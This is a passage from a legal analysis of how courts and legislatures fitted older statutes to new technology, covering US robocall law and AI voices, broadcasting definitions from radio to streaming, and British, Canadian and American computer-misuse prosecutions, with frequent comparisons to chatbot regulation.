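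Facebook texted Noah Duguid warnings that somebody had tried to log in to his account, although he had no account. Its system had stored his number and texted it automatically, without generating it at random. Duguid argued that the phrase about a number generator applied only to "produce", so equipment that stored and dialled numbers was an autodialer. He pointed out that nobody needs a generator to store a number, and that Congress wanted to protect people's privacy. Facebook argued that the phrase applied to both "store" and "produce".

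In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with Facebook. It relied partly on the comma before the phrase, which suggests that the phrase qualifies everything before it. The Court also noted that Duguid's reading would make an ordinary smartphone an autodialer, because it stores numbers and can dial them automatically, and its owner could break the law by using it normally. Duguid warned that the Court's reading would leave people exposed to newer equipment, and the Court answered that his quarrel was with Congress. Amanda Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* described the equipment the definition still covers as obsolescent.

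The clause contained no brand name, but it described a mechanism that companies stopped needing once they had lists of customers' numbers. Congress did not replace the definition. Florida reacted within three months with a state law on sales calls made with an automated system for the "selection or dialing" of numbers, which does not mention a number generator. This wording was so broad that businesses faced a wave of lawsuits, and in 2023 the state legislature narrowed it by changing "or" to "and".

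A separate part of the 1991 Act requires consent for calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". This wording describes what the person who answers hears, whatever equipment placed the call. The Supreme Court noted in *Duguid* that its decision did not affect this provision.

In January 2024 nearly 10,000 voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. According to TCPAWorld's *New Hampshire Deepfake Scandal TCPA Lawsuit* (2025), Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired a magician to help make it. On 8 February the FCC (2024) announced a unanimous ruling, effective immediately, that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act. As quoted by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2024), the ruling covers "current AI technologies that resemble human voices", and the commissioners rejected any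 exception for technology claimed to be equivalent to a live agent.

Wilson Sonsini's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Are “Artificial” Under the TCPA* pointed out that the Act does not define the important terms, so a company has some room to argue for a narrow reading. But Congress wrote "artificial or prerecorded", so "artificial" must cover something besides recordings, and a computer-synthesised voice is the obvious candidate. The machines people hated in 1991 played a tape and could not respond, whereas an AI agent can hold a conversation and take a person off its list when asked. That difference is a better argument for changing the law than for reading it narrowly.

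The rule applies to calls made to a person, so a companion chatbot that telephoned a fourteen-year-old without consent would break it, but the rule would not apply if the child rang the chatbot. Consent can also be easy to obtain through a sign-up form. The FCC later proposed requiring people to agree clearly and conspicuously to AI calls specifically, according to Mondaq's *Let's Be Real AI TCPA Lawsuits Are on the Rise*.

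### Courts no longer bound by the FCC

The FCC's ruling on AI voices would once have been binding in almost every lawsuit about an AI robocall. Under the Hobbs Act, anyone challenging the validity of most FCC orders must do so in a federal appeals court within 60 days. After that, many judges believed they had to apply the FCC's reading, even against a company founded after the deadline.

*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v McKesson* ended that. The clinic had sued over unsolicited faxes under the 1991 Act, and during the case the FCC ruled that an online service that receives faxes and delivers them like email is not a "telephone facsimile machine". The trial judge considered himself bound by the ruling and narrowed the claim. On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed by six to three, holding that a trial judge in such a lawsuit must interpret the statute independently, while giving the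 agency's view "appropriate respect" (SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*). As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) explained, the appeal courts' exclusive power over FCC orders does not prevent later disputes about what a statute means. A defendant can now dispute the FCC's interpretation years after it has ruled.

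A company that uses AI voices may therefore ask any trial judge to reject the 2024 ruling. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) doubted that this would work, because the Act's words already cover an artificial voice without the FCC's help. No court appears to have decided the point since *McLaughlin*. In March 2025, before that judgment, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused to dismiss claims against two companies that allegedly helped to send the Biden calls. A lawsuit filed in Texas in July 2026 may produce a ruling. It accuses three connected law firms of using AI-generated calls to find clients, according to Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*.

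Judges have disagreed about whether text messages are "calls", as the FCC had treated them since 2003. The first text message was sent in December 1992, a year after the Act. In *Radvansky v 1-800-Flowers.com* (2026), a federal judge in Georgia looked at the question with "fresh eyes" because of *McLaughlin*, according to the *TCPA Tracker* (2026). The judge read "telephone call" as people understood it before texting existed and dismissed the claim. In February 2026, *When Is a Text a Call?* (Backman and Taub, 2026) reported that a federal judge in Louisiana had reached the opposite result in *McGonigle v Shopperschoice.com*.

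The appeal courts have also disagreed about whether texts are calls. The Ninth Circuit held that they are in *Howard v Republican National Committee* on 13 January 2026, but on 14 July the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, held in *Steidinger v Blackstone Medical Services* that they are not "telephone calls". The plaintiffs in *Steidinger* said they had kept receiving marketing texts after replying "STOP" or joining the national do-not-call list, according to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”*.

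Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) regarded the rulings as a direct conflict that the Supreme Court would probably take up. The conflict is slightly narrower, because the courts were interpreting different provisions of the Act. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting the part on autodialers and artificial voices, which uses "call", and the Seventh Circuit was interpreting the clause that lets people sue over breaches of the do-not-call rules, which uses "telephone call". Still, people in different states now have different protection against the same message under the same statute.

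*Howard* also limits the rule on artificial voices. The Republican National Committee had texted a video with a recorded voice, and the court held that this was not a call "using" such a voice because the recipient had to press play. According to *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback* (Backman and Taub, 2026), the judges reasoned that Congress wanted to spare people the nuisance of answering the phone to a robot. A company could try to extend the holding to a call that a human starts and then hands to an AI voice. The same reasoning would probably put a companion chatbot's voice messages outside the rule if the user has to open them.

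The FCC can still change the rule's practical effect without reinterpreting it. Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, has asked it to let political callers use prerecorded or AI voices on mobile phones without prior consent, subject to limits on the number of calls and a right to opt out. Opponents include FCC commissioner Anna Gomez and the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). Stephen Rouzer's *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, warns of more unwanted calls and of deepfakes that imitate familiar voices. The petition was pending on 20 October, two weeks before the elections. If the FCC grants it, courts may find the exemption harder to ignore than the 2024 ruling, because the 1991 Act expressly lets the FCC exempt calls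 to mobile phones if the recipient is not charged.

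## How did broadcasting law take in cable, streaming and online video?

Broadcasting began with radio, and companies have since delivered programmes by cable, from rented antennas and over the internet. Each new method led to disputes over whether older legal terms covered it. Those terms defined three kinds of things: constitutional powers, which determine what a legislature may make laws about; regulators' remits, which determine which companies an agency may supervise; and private rights such as copyright, which allow their owners to sue. Judges tend to read constitutional powers generously, because constitutions are hard to amend and a wide reading only permits a legislature to act. A wide reading of a private right can leave a company owing damages for something it believed was lawful. The scope definition of an online safety law sets a regulator's remit, so the rulings on remits are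 the closest guides to how a court would treat a chatbot.

### Radio as a "like service" in Australia

The Australian Constitution lets the federal parliament make laws about "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". In September 1934 an inspector, Roy Brislan, found an unlicensed radio at Dulcie Williams's home in Sydney, and a magistrate fined her £1. Williams argued that the licensing law was invalid because Parliament had no power over broadcasting.

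The drafters of the Australian Constitution probably chose the words "other like services" with future inventions in mind. Chin (2000), in *Technological Change and the Australian Constitution*, recounts how Richard Threlfall, a Sydney physics professor, told a scientific association that included several drafters about the German experiments that led to wireless telegraphy. In 1891 the drafters tried a power over "the transmission of information by any natural power" and then dropped it. Bernhard Wise, Threlfall's brother-in-law, proposed the final wording in 1897, and the constitutional convention accepted it with almost no debate.

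Samuel Griffith, who worked on the 1891 draft and became Chief Justice, wrote in 1908 that the power extended to wireless telegraphy and "any future discoveries of a like kind". Government lawyers relied on that remark in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion No. 1453*, after people prosecuted for owning unlicensed radios in 1929 began to challenge the law. But Griffith wrote before regular broadcasting existed. Wireless telegraphy mostly carried a message from one operator to another, whereas a radio station sends the same programme to anyone who tunes in.

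In *The King against Brislan; Ex parte Williams* (1935), five of six judges in the High Court of Australia held that the federal power over "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services" covered broadcasting, but for different reasons. Justice Starke looked at the means of transmission, since telegraphs, telephones and broadcasting all used electricity. Chief Justice Latham objected that power stations also use electricity, and that a power over the post is not a power over horses merely because the post office uses them. He thought broadcasting was a form of telephony or, failing that, a "like" service because of its function, since all the listed services were "communication services". Justices Rich and Evatt also classed broadcasting as telephonic, and added that a constitutional power meant to provide for unknown developments should be read widely. Justice McTiernan followed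 a 1932 ruling by the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for both Canada and Australia, that "telegraphs" in Canada's constitution included broadcasting.

Justice Dixon dissented. He accepted that the power covered every future way of providing the listed services, including ways nobody had thought of in 1900. But he thought broadcasting was a different kind of service, because letters, telegrams and telephone calls let one person reach another, while a radio listener can't reach anybody. "There is no inter-communication", he wrote. He also objected to the majority's reasoning for calling broadcasting a "telephonic service". Broadcasting uses telephone technology and serves the public, he argued, but those two facts together don't make it the kind of service the drafters listed.

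Dixon's account fits the list better than Latham's. "Communication" is so general that it would also include a newspaper, which nobody would call a postal or telephonic service. Latham had a fair point, though, that a message need not be private or have a single recipient, since the earliest telegraphs were semaphores that anyone in sight could read.

The judges also had to interpret the Wireless Telegraphy Act 1905, which made it an offence to keep equipment for receiving "messages" without permission. Although this was a criminal statute rather than a constitution, the majority read its words just as widely. Starke thought that Parliament could not have meant to leave broadcasting unregulated. Dixon replied that a message goes to a definite person or group. He argued that a speaker who addresses a crowd through loudspeakers does not send each listener a message, and that a broadcast differs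 only in that the crowd is scattered.

In *Jones v Commonwealth (No 2)* (1965), the High Court applied the same constitutional power to television. The plaintiffs did not dispute that it covered television broadcasts, which several judges regarded as the inevitable result of *Brislan*, but they argued that it did not cover making programmes. The majority held that making programmes was incidental to broadcasting them. Justice Windeyer preferred Dixon's view but considered himself bound by *Brislan*. Justice Menzies dissented, objecting that the majority was treating the list as if it included the words "broadcasting" and "television".

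G. J. Davies (1965), in a case note in the *Federal Law Review*, thought the majority had "skated over" what the service was. Davies argued that if any service delivered by telephone technology was a telephonic service, the government could publish novels, post them to people who paid a reader's licence fee and call that a postal service. Davies doubted the judges would have accepted this, but saw little difference between the novels and the Australian Broadcasting Commission's programmes.

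Chin agreed that the reasoning in these cases was weak and suspected that the judges had widened the meaning of the old words because they wanted national regulation of new technology. Chin still supported the results, but argued that judges should openly base their decisions in such cases on the purpose of the power.

Australian judges have been stricter with ordinary statutes. In *Challenges for Interpretation in Light of Evolving Technologies*, Selvadurai, Salter and Gillies describe a 1988 case in which a New South Wales court held that a videotape was not a "motion picture film" under a stamp duty exemption. Justice Kirby was willing to apply general language to later technology, but he reasoned that this language was not general and that Parliament could easily add videotapes. In 1986 the High Court, applying the law as it stood before a 1984 amendment, refused copyright protection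 to a program stored in a silicon chip. Chief Justice Gibbs explained that even a liberal interpretation could not depart altogether from the statute's language.

*Brislan* would make it difficult for a chatbot company to challenge the Australian Parliament's power to regulate it. Latham expected that "a new form of communication" could qualify as a like service, and a service that answers questions over the internet is arguably one. The company would have a better case on Dixon's view, because a standalone chatbot, like a radio station, doesn't put one person in touch with another. Even then, Parliament could perhaps rely on its separate power over corporations.

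### Cable television and two American statutes

Early cable systems in the United States picked up television broadcasts with a tall antenna and sent them by wire to homes with poor reception. The Communications Act of 1934, which created the FCC, did not mention cable television. In 1959 the FCC announced that it "did not intend to regulate" cable and would recommend legislation instead, but Congress passed none. By 1966 the FCC was regulating cable anyway, because it feared that systems carrying programmes from distant cities would take viewers away from local stations.

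In *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held, without a dissent, that the FCC had authority over cable systems. A San Diego broadcaster had complained that cable companies were bringing in stations from Los Angeles. The FCC barred the companies from expanding into areas they had not served on 15 February 1966 until it had held hearings, and an appeal court ruled that it had no authority to do so. The Supreme Court disagreed because Congress had applied the Communications Act to "all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio", and a cable system that relays broadcasts communicates by wire. The Court added that the FCC's earlier requests for legislation did not show that it lacked the power, since an agency may ask Congress to remove a doubt.

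In *Southwestern* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the FCC to measures "reasonably ancillary" to its responsibility for television broadcasting. In 1972 the justices upheld, by five to four, a rule that larger cable systems must produce programmes of their own. In 1979 they struck down rules that required cable companies to open channels to the public, because the 1934 Act forbade the FCC to treat broadcasters as common carriers, which must serve everyone. Congress gave the FCC express authority over cable in 1984. Until then, the agency could regulate cable under the 1934 Act's general wording, but companies could challenge each new rule as too remote from broadcasting.

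One week after *Southwestern*, the same court ruled on cable and copyright in *Fortnightly Corp v United Artists* (1968). The case concerned a private right, the exclusive right of copyright owners under the Copyright Act of 1909 to "perform" their works in public. Fortnightly ran cable systems in two West Virginia towns where hills blocked television signals, and it had relayed stations' broadcasts of films that United Artists owned.

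The majority reasoned that broadcasters perform and viewers do not. It treated a cable system like a viewer because the system did much the same job as an antenna that a viewer might put on the roof. The government's lawyers had urged a compromise that would balance copyright and communications policy, but the majority left that to Congress. Justice Fortas dissented and would have followed a 1931 ruling that a hotel "performed" music when it relayed radio broadcasts to its guests' rooms.

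By the time of *Teleprompter Corp v CBS* (1974), cable companies were importing signals from hundreds of miles away, selling advertisements and making programmes. The comparison with a rooftop antenna was now much weaker, since a viewer's own antenna could not have received those signals. The court still held, by six to three, that relaying a broadcast was not a performance. The majority thought litigation under a copyright law more than half a century old could not deal with changes in the industry's business.

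The same cable equipment could thus be "communication by wire" under one statute but not a "performance" under another, mainly because the 1934 Act was worded to cover a broad field and the 1909 Act a specific activity. The consequences of each ruling also mattered. The FCC could write rules for the future and make exceptions, whereas a ruling for United Artists would have exposed cable companies to copyright claims for programmes they had been relaying for years.

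When Congress rewrote the copyright statute in 1976, it defined showing a film's images "in any sequence" as a performance. It also defined public performance to include transmitting a performance to the public "by means of any device or process", whether people receive it together or separately, at the same time or at different times. Congress also gave cable companies a licence to relay broadcasts without negotiating with each copyright owner, in return for fees set by statute. A court could not have created this arrangement, because judges can decide whether a company infringes but cannot set up a national system of fees.

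### Aereo and "guilt by resemblance"

Aereo, a start-up launched in 2012, tried to stay outside the new copyright definition. It filled a warehouse with thousands of coin-sized antennas. When a subscriber chose a programme, the system assigned that person an antenna, saved a separate copy in the subscriber's own folder and streamed it a few seconds later. Aereo argued that it merely supplied equipment, like a shop that sells antennas. It also argued that it transmitted nothing "to the public", because each stream came from one subscriber's copy and went only to that subscriber.

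In *American Broadcasting Companies v Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six to three. Justice Breyer wrote for the majority that Congress had amended copyright law in 1976 to cover cable systems, and that Aereo had an "overwhelming likeness" to them. A cable system sent signals constantly and Aereo sent them only on request, but Breyer thought this difference meant nothing to viewers or broadcasters. He also held that a company can transmit a performance to the public through many separate communications if it shows the same images and sounds to many unrelated people.

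Justice Scalia, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, called this "guilt by resemblance". Lower courts had used the rule that a company directly infringes copyright only by its own deliberate act, and Scalia thought the subscriber chose and played the programme. He contrasted Aereo with video-on-demand services, which choose the films they offer, and wrote that it was more like a copy shop that gives its customers a library card.

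Scalia objected mainly to the majority's method. Under the statute, the question was whether a company performs, but the majority had considered whether it looked like a cable system. He argued that Congress had not written that test, that the majority's evidence for it came largely from fragments of legislative history, and that the two kinds of system differed in who picked the programme, which was the difference that mattered. The majority said its ruling would not settle the status of cloud storage or other new services, but Scalia complained that the test had no criteria and expected courts to need years, perhaps decades, to work out which automated systems were similar enough to cable. He shared the majority's feeling that Aereo's business ought not to be allowed, but he thought broadcasters should pursue their other copyright claims and Congress should close any remaining loophole.

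Later events partly supported Scalia. Aereo argued that if it was enough like a cable system to infringe, it was also entitled to the cable licence, which would have let it keep operating for a statutory fee. A federal judge in New York rejected this in October 2014, and the company filed for bankruptcy the next month. The licence depended on a separate definition of "cable system", which the Copyright Office had long read as excluding internet services.

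The majority's reasoning was stronger than the phrase "guilt by resemblance" suggests, because the 1976 wording covers transmission by "any device or process" to people in separate places and at different times. Those words cover Aereo's streams largely without the comparison to cable. An argument from resemblance is most dangerous when a new service fits the purpose of a law but not its words. For example, teenagers may spend their evenings on a companion chatbot as they do on social media, but that similarity does not supply the second user that the UK definition of a user-to-user service requires.

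*Aereo* is also of limited help to a regulator who wants to treat a chatbot's separate conversations as one public service. Breyer could disregard the individual antennas because all the subscribers watched the same programme. A chatbot writes a new reply for each person, so other users are not reading the message the fifteen-year-old receives.

### When is a website like television?

Like Australia's drafters, EU legislators told judges to look for resemblance. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive of 2010 regulated on-demand video as well as television, and its definitions set the regulators' remit. An audiovisual media service had to be under a provider's editorial responsibility, and its "principal purpose" had to be providing programmes to inform, entertain or educate the general public. A programme had to be "comparable" in form and content to television broadcasting.

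The website of an Austrian newspaper, the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, had a video section with more than 300 clips. They lasted from 30 seconds to several minutes and covered local events, sport, film trailers and craft activities for children. Few of them related to the paper's articles. The Austrian regulator decided that the section was an on-demand audiovisual media service, and New Media Online, which ran the site, challenged the decision.

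In *New Media Online* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper website's video section could be a regulated service on its own if it had its own content and function and was not just an inseparable complement to the written articles. National judges should not look only at the website as a whole. The court also held that short clips could be comparable to television because they competed for the same audience, and the directive set no minimum length for programmes. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had recommended excluding newspaper websites and their video sections. He thought the legislators had wanted to regulate services that competed directly with television, not the multimedia sites that had since become common.

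The ruling stops a company from avoiding the rules by placing a video service inside a newspaper. It also makes a website's status depend on its layout, since the same clips would probably fall outside the rules if editors placed each one beside a related article. ChatGPT raises the same question of whether part of a service can be regulated separately, but its search and conversation functions are harder to separate than a newspaper's text and video.

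In *Peugeot Deutschland v Deutsche Umwelthilfe* (2018), Peugeot argued that its YouTube channel was an audiovisual media service because German law exempted such services from a rule on car advertising. It had posted a 15-second advertisement for a sports car without the fuel consumption and emissions figures that the rule required. An environmental group brought the case, but the outcome depended on the same definition that determines which services regulators oversee. The court ruled against Peugeot because the principal purpose of a promotional channel is to sell the company's products, even if some of the videos also inform or entertain. Companies argue for whichever category burdens them least, so a regulator that widens a definition should check which exemptions come with it.

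The EU amended the directive in November 2018. The new text covers a "dissociable section" of a service, in line with *New Media Online*, and defines a programme "irrespective of its length", dropping the comparison to television. It also added a category for video-sharing platforms, such as YouTube, which organise videos but have no editorial responsibility for them. These platforms must take appropriate measures to protect children from harmful videos and the public from incitement to violence or hatred. In Britain, Ofcom enforced a version of these rules from November 2020 until the Online Safety Act replaced them in July 2025.

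The change replaced a test of whether a service resembled television with a description of what platforms do, which was easier to apply but tied to the platforms of 2018. A user-generated video, for example, is one that a user created and that they or another user uploaded. That can cover a clip that somebody makes with an AI tool and posts, but not one that a chatbot generates for a person who keeps it, because nobody has uploaded it to a platform. The older category of "programme" is also a poor fit, since a programme must be an item in a schedule or catalogue and a chatbot makes video on request. Text replies are outside the directive because both definitions require moving images.

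### Canada's internet providers and streaming services

Canada's Broadcasting Act of 1991 defined broadcasting as the transmission of programmes "by radio waves or other means of telecommunication" for reception by the public. In 1999 the regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), concluded that this definition already covered some online audio and video, but exempted it from regulation because it saw no need for licences.

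Groups representing actors, writers, directors and producers later wanted internet providers to help pay for Canadian programmes, as cable companies did. They argued that a provider transmits programmes when its customers watch them online. The CRTC asked the courts whether its powers covered internet providers. In *Reference re Broadcasting Act* (2012) the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that they did not, at least when providers only supply access to the internet. The court reasoned that the Act's cultural aims, such as offering a variety of Canadian programmes, made sense only for companies with some control over programming. It also relied on an 1891 decision that a telephone company did not "transmit" its customers' messages when it neither knew nor controlled what they said.

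The judges asked which company was responsible for the programmes, without denying that the internet can carry broadcasts. American judges similarly ask who provided the information in online immunity cases. On that approach, a chatbot company is in a weaker position than an internet provider because it supplies the words as well as the connection.

Canada's Online Streaming Act, which became law on 27 April 2023, added a class of "online undertakings" that transmit programmes over the internet. This expressly brought services such as Netflix and Spotify within the remit of the regulator, the CRTC. The Act also replaced much of the old licensing system with conditions and orders. In June 2024 the CRTC ordered larger streaming companies to contribute 5% of their Canadian revenue to Canadian content. Apple, Amazon and Spotify challenged the order, and in December 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal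 suspended the payments while it considered their case.

Amateur video was the hardest drafting problem. Parliament excluded programmes that users upload to social media for other users, but let the CRTC bring some back in by regulation, taking into account whether a programme earns revenue. Critics, including Geist, thought this gave the regulator too much power over what ordinary people post.

A chatbot that answers in writing remains outside the Canadian definition, because a "program" does not include images that consist mainly of text. A chatbot that speaks or generates video is harder to classify. When the CRTC considered the internet in 1999, it reasoned that material which an individual user shapes into a unique, one-to-one experience is not for "reception by the public". A private conversation with a chatbot fits that description better than the customised websites the CRTC had in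 mind.

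## Why did early prosecutions for computer hacking fail, and what did the new laws change?

In the early 1980s, prosecutors in Canada and Britain had no offence written for breaking into computers, so they used laws about telephone lines and forged documents. The highest court in each country refused to extend those laws to cover it, and each parliament then passed new ones. Britain's, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, is still in force. Judges have had little trouble with the Act's use of the word "computer", but its wording for what a hacker does to one has caused repeated disputes, and Parliament has had to rewrite one of the main offences.

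### A university computer and a borrowed password

Michael McLaughlin, a student at the University of Alberta, used the university's computer without permission. Prosecutors charged him under a section of Canada's Criminal Code that made it theft to use "any telecommunication facility" dishonestly. The Code defined telecommunication as sending or receiving signals of any kind by wire, radio or another electromagnetic system, and signals passed along the wires between the computer and its terminals.

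In *R v McLaughlin* (1980), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the computer was not a telecommunication facility because its function was to calculate and to process and store information, and the wires only gave people access to it. The judges looked at what the system was mainly for, as the EU's Court of Justice later did with Gmail. The definition was about as broad as the one that had brought the telephone within the meaning of "telegraph" in the *Edison* case a century earlier, but that case concerned a monopoly, whereas McLaughlin faced a conviction for theft. In 1985 the Canadian Parliament made it an offence to obtain a "computer service" dishonestly.

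In the British case, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold broke into Prestel, British Telecom's online information service, between October 1984 and January 1985. They logged in from home with other people's identification numbers and passwords, read information they had no right to see, altered data and ran up charges on other customers' accounts, mainly to show off their skill.

Prosecutors used the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, which punishes anyone who makes a "false instrument" so that somebody will accept it as genuine. The Act had modernised the law of forgery, and an instrument could now be a disc, a tape, a sound track "or other device" on which information "is recorded or stored by mechanical, electronic or other means". The Act also covered deceiving a machine as well as a person.

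The two men had only typed on a keyboard, so it was hard to identify a forged object, such as a cheque, that they had made. The prosecution did not identify the false instrument until the trial judge asked about it at the end of its case. On appeal, the Crown pointed to a small area of the Prestel computer that briefly held each customer's number and password while the computer checked them against its records. The area was then cleared. The Crown argued that, while it held these details, the chips were a device on which information was stored, and that the hackers had made it false by sending somebody else's details.

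In the House of Lords' *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), Lord Brandon rejected this argument and the other four judges agreed with him. He held that recording or storing something, in the ordinary sense of the words, means preserving it for "an appreciable time" in order to retrieve it later. The rest of the definition supported him because it listed discs, tapes and sound tracks, which people use to keep things. The Court of Appeal had also noted that forgery needs a person or machine to accept the false instrument as genuine, but on the Crown's case the machine that accepted it was the instrument itself. Lord Lane, giving that court's judgment, called the prosecution a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act "not designed to fit them".

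The 1981 Act failed because its drafters had assumed that a forger makes something that lasts. The Act was only three years old when the hacking began, and it covered every means of storing information, so neither its age nor a reference to outdated equipment explains the failure. A few more words would have extended it to things that exist only briefly. The copyright Act that Parliament passed later in 1988 states that copying includes making transient copies, so the memory chip that the judge discussed in *Getty* could be an infringing copy for a fraction of a second.

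Some other prosecutions succeeded. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage because he had altered the magnetic particles on the computer's discs, even though nobody could see the damage. The law of criminal damage did not cover an intruder who only looked around.

### The Computer Misuse Act

Five days after the House of Lords decided *Gold*, a Home Office minister told Parliament that the government was waiting for advice from the Law Commission, the body that recommends changes to English law (Hansard, 1988). The Commission first concentrated on unauthorised access, but computer manufacturers and banks persuaded it to recommend two more offences in its final report of October 1989 (Ormerod and Laird, *Computer misuse offences*, 2021). Michael Colvin, a backbench MP, introduced a bill based on the report, and it became law on 29 June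 1990.

Section 1 made it an offence to cause a computer to "perform any function" with intent to get access that one knows to be unauthorised. Section 2 set a heavier penalty for doing this in order to commit a further crime, such as theft. Section 3 covered unauthorised modification of a computer's contents, including by viruses.

Section 1 avoided the problem in *Gold* because a prosecutor doesn't need to identify an instrument or show that the computer stored anything. An attempt to log in is enough, even if it fails. Reading a confidential document over a colleague's shoulder is not an offence under the section, because the reader has not made a computer do anything.

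The first prosecution failed over the phrase "any computer". A former shop assistant had returned to the shop and keyed a large discount for himself into its computerised till. The trial judge thought the Act applied only when one computer was used to gain access to another, and stopped the case. In 1992 the Court of Appeal corrected this mistake for later cases, holding that the Act also covers someone who misuses a single computer directly, but the acquittal stood.

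MacEwan (2008), in *The Computer Misuse Act 1990*, argued that Parliament had acted too soon. In this view, judges were coping well enough with the law on criminal damage, and waiting a few more years would have let Parliament study the problem and legislate with the internet in mind. The delay might have produced better wording for section 3, but it would have left people free to read other people's private messages in the meantime.

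### A machine that nobody defined

The Act does not define "computer". The Law Commission thought it would be "foolish" to try, according to Ormerod and Laird, and left courts to give the word the meaning it had at the time of each case. Some MPs tried to add a definition because they feared the Act would cover too many devices.

By 2004 the worry was instead that the Computer Misuse Act covered too few devices. Several organisations told an inquiry by the All Party Internet Group, a group of MPs and peers, that the Act should mention palmtops, mobile devices or routers. The group asked witnesses for a case in which the lack of a definition of "computer" had caused difficulty, and nobody could name one. The Home Office had "never come across a case" where a court had read the word too narrowly. *Revision of the Computer Misuse Act* (2004), the group's report, advised the government to leave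 the word undefined.

Courts can start from Lord Hoffmann's rough definition of a computer, given in a 1997 case about a breath-testing machine, as "a device for storing, processing and retrieving information". The Crown Prosecution Service cites it in its guidance for prosecutors, *Computer Misuse Act*. Ormerod and Laird suggest that traffic lights that change at fixed intervals are not computers, but lights that respond to the amount of traffic are. They doubt that an old washing machine with several programmes qualifies, but think that one its owner can control by phone probably does. The word "computer" has therefore covered new devices without amendment, although the status of some will be uncertain until a court decides.

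The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 defines a computer as any electronic or other "high speed data processing device", but excludes automated typewriters, portable hand-held calculators and similar devices. The general part of the definition has aged well, and in 2011 a federal appeal court held that it included an ordinary mobile phone. The exclusions have aged less well, since few people have needed an exemption for a typewriter in the last thirty years.

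### What "unauthorised" means for an insider

The 1990 Act treats access as unauthorised if the person is not entitled to "control access of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. A stranger using a stolen password clearly meets this definition. Employees are harder to classify, because their employer lets them into the system but limits what they may do there.

Two married police officers, the Bignells, asked police computer operators to check on the Police National Computer who owned two cars parked outside an ex-wife's house. They knew the Commissioner of the Metropolitan Police had ruled that officers could use the computer only for police work. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), the High Court held that they had not broken the Computer Misuse Act 1990. According to O'Hanlon (1997), in *Access to police computer was authorised*, the judges reasoned that the officers had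 authority to see this sort of data, though they had seen it for an improper purpose. Parliament had aimed the Act at people who break into computer systems, while data protection law covered misuse of the information.

The legal scholar J.C. Smith compared this to inviting somebody into one's study to read the books. A guest who goes in to drink the sherry instead has entered without permission. The court's alternative was also weaker than it sounded, because in *R v Brown* (1996), a data protection case reported by The Independent, the House of Lords had held that a person does not "use" data merely by calling it up on a screen.

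Two years after *Bignell*, the House of Lords had to decide whether to extradite a man called Allison to the United States for trial. He had allegedly conspired with a credit analyst at American Express in Florida. She was authorised to work on certain customers' accounts but opened others and passed on the details, which the gang used to forge cards and take about $1 million from cash machines. The lower courts had followed *Bignell* and found no unauthorised access, because the analyst was allowed to see data of that kind.

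SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999) reports how the Lords corrected this. The Lords read "of the kind in question" in the Act as referring to kinds of access, such as copying or altering data, not kinds of data. Permission to open one customer's account therefore did not extend to another's, and the analyst's access was unauthorised.

The Lords nevertheless thought the result in *Bignell* was probably right. The officers had not used the computer themselves, and the operators who did had authority to answer requests from police officers. MacEwan found this unconvincing, because English law normally treats a person who tricks an innocent agent into doing something as having done it. On the Lords' reasoning, an officer who searches the database for private reasons can be guilty, while one who lies to an operator to get the same search may not be. The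 Crown Prosecution Service now tells its lawyers to check whether the employer clearly defined the limits of the employee's authority.

American judges considered almost the same facts in *Van Buren v United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The man who paid him was working with the FBI. Van Buren had a valid login, so prosecutors relied on the part of the 1986 Act that covers anyone who "exceeds authorized access". The Act defines this as using authorised access to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain".

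The Supreme Court ruled for Van Buren by six to three. Justice Barrett's majority took the word "so" to refer back to access by computer. On that reading, a person exceeds authorised access by opening files, folders or databases that are off limits, not by opening available ones for a bad reason. The majority also noted that Congress had removed a reference to a user's purposes from the Act. It added that, on the government's reading, employees who sent a personal email from a work computer against company policy could be criminals. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought that a person who may use property for one purpose has no general right to it, and gave the example of a valet who takes a customer's car for a joyride.

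The majority expressly left open whether only technical barriers make a file off limits or whether a written policy can do so too. The analyst in *Allison* was able to open the forbidden accounts, and only her instructions barred her from doing so. Her conduct is a crime under English law but might not be under American law.

### Five million emails

David Lennon was sixteen when the insurance company Domestic and General dismissed him after three months' work. At the end of January 2004 he downloaded a "mail-bombing" program called Avalanche and used it to email the company, with the program set to "mail until stopped". Most of the emails appeared to come from the company's human resources manager, and the last one read "it won't stop". The company's servers received an estimated five million emails, although the judgment elsewhere puts the total at half a million.

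Prosecutors charged him under section 3 with causing an unauthorised modification. The defence did not dispute that the emails modified the server, because each one added data to it and adding data counted as modification under the Act. It argued that the modification was authorised, because a company that runs an email server consents to receiving emails. On that argument, each message was lawful and so were all of them together. The youth court agreed and dismissed the charge.

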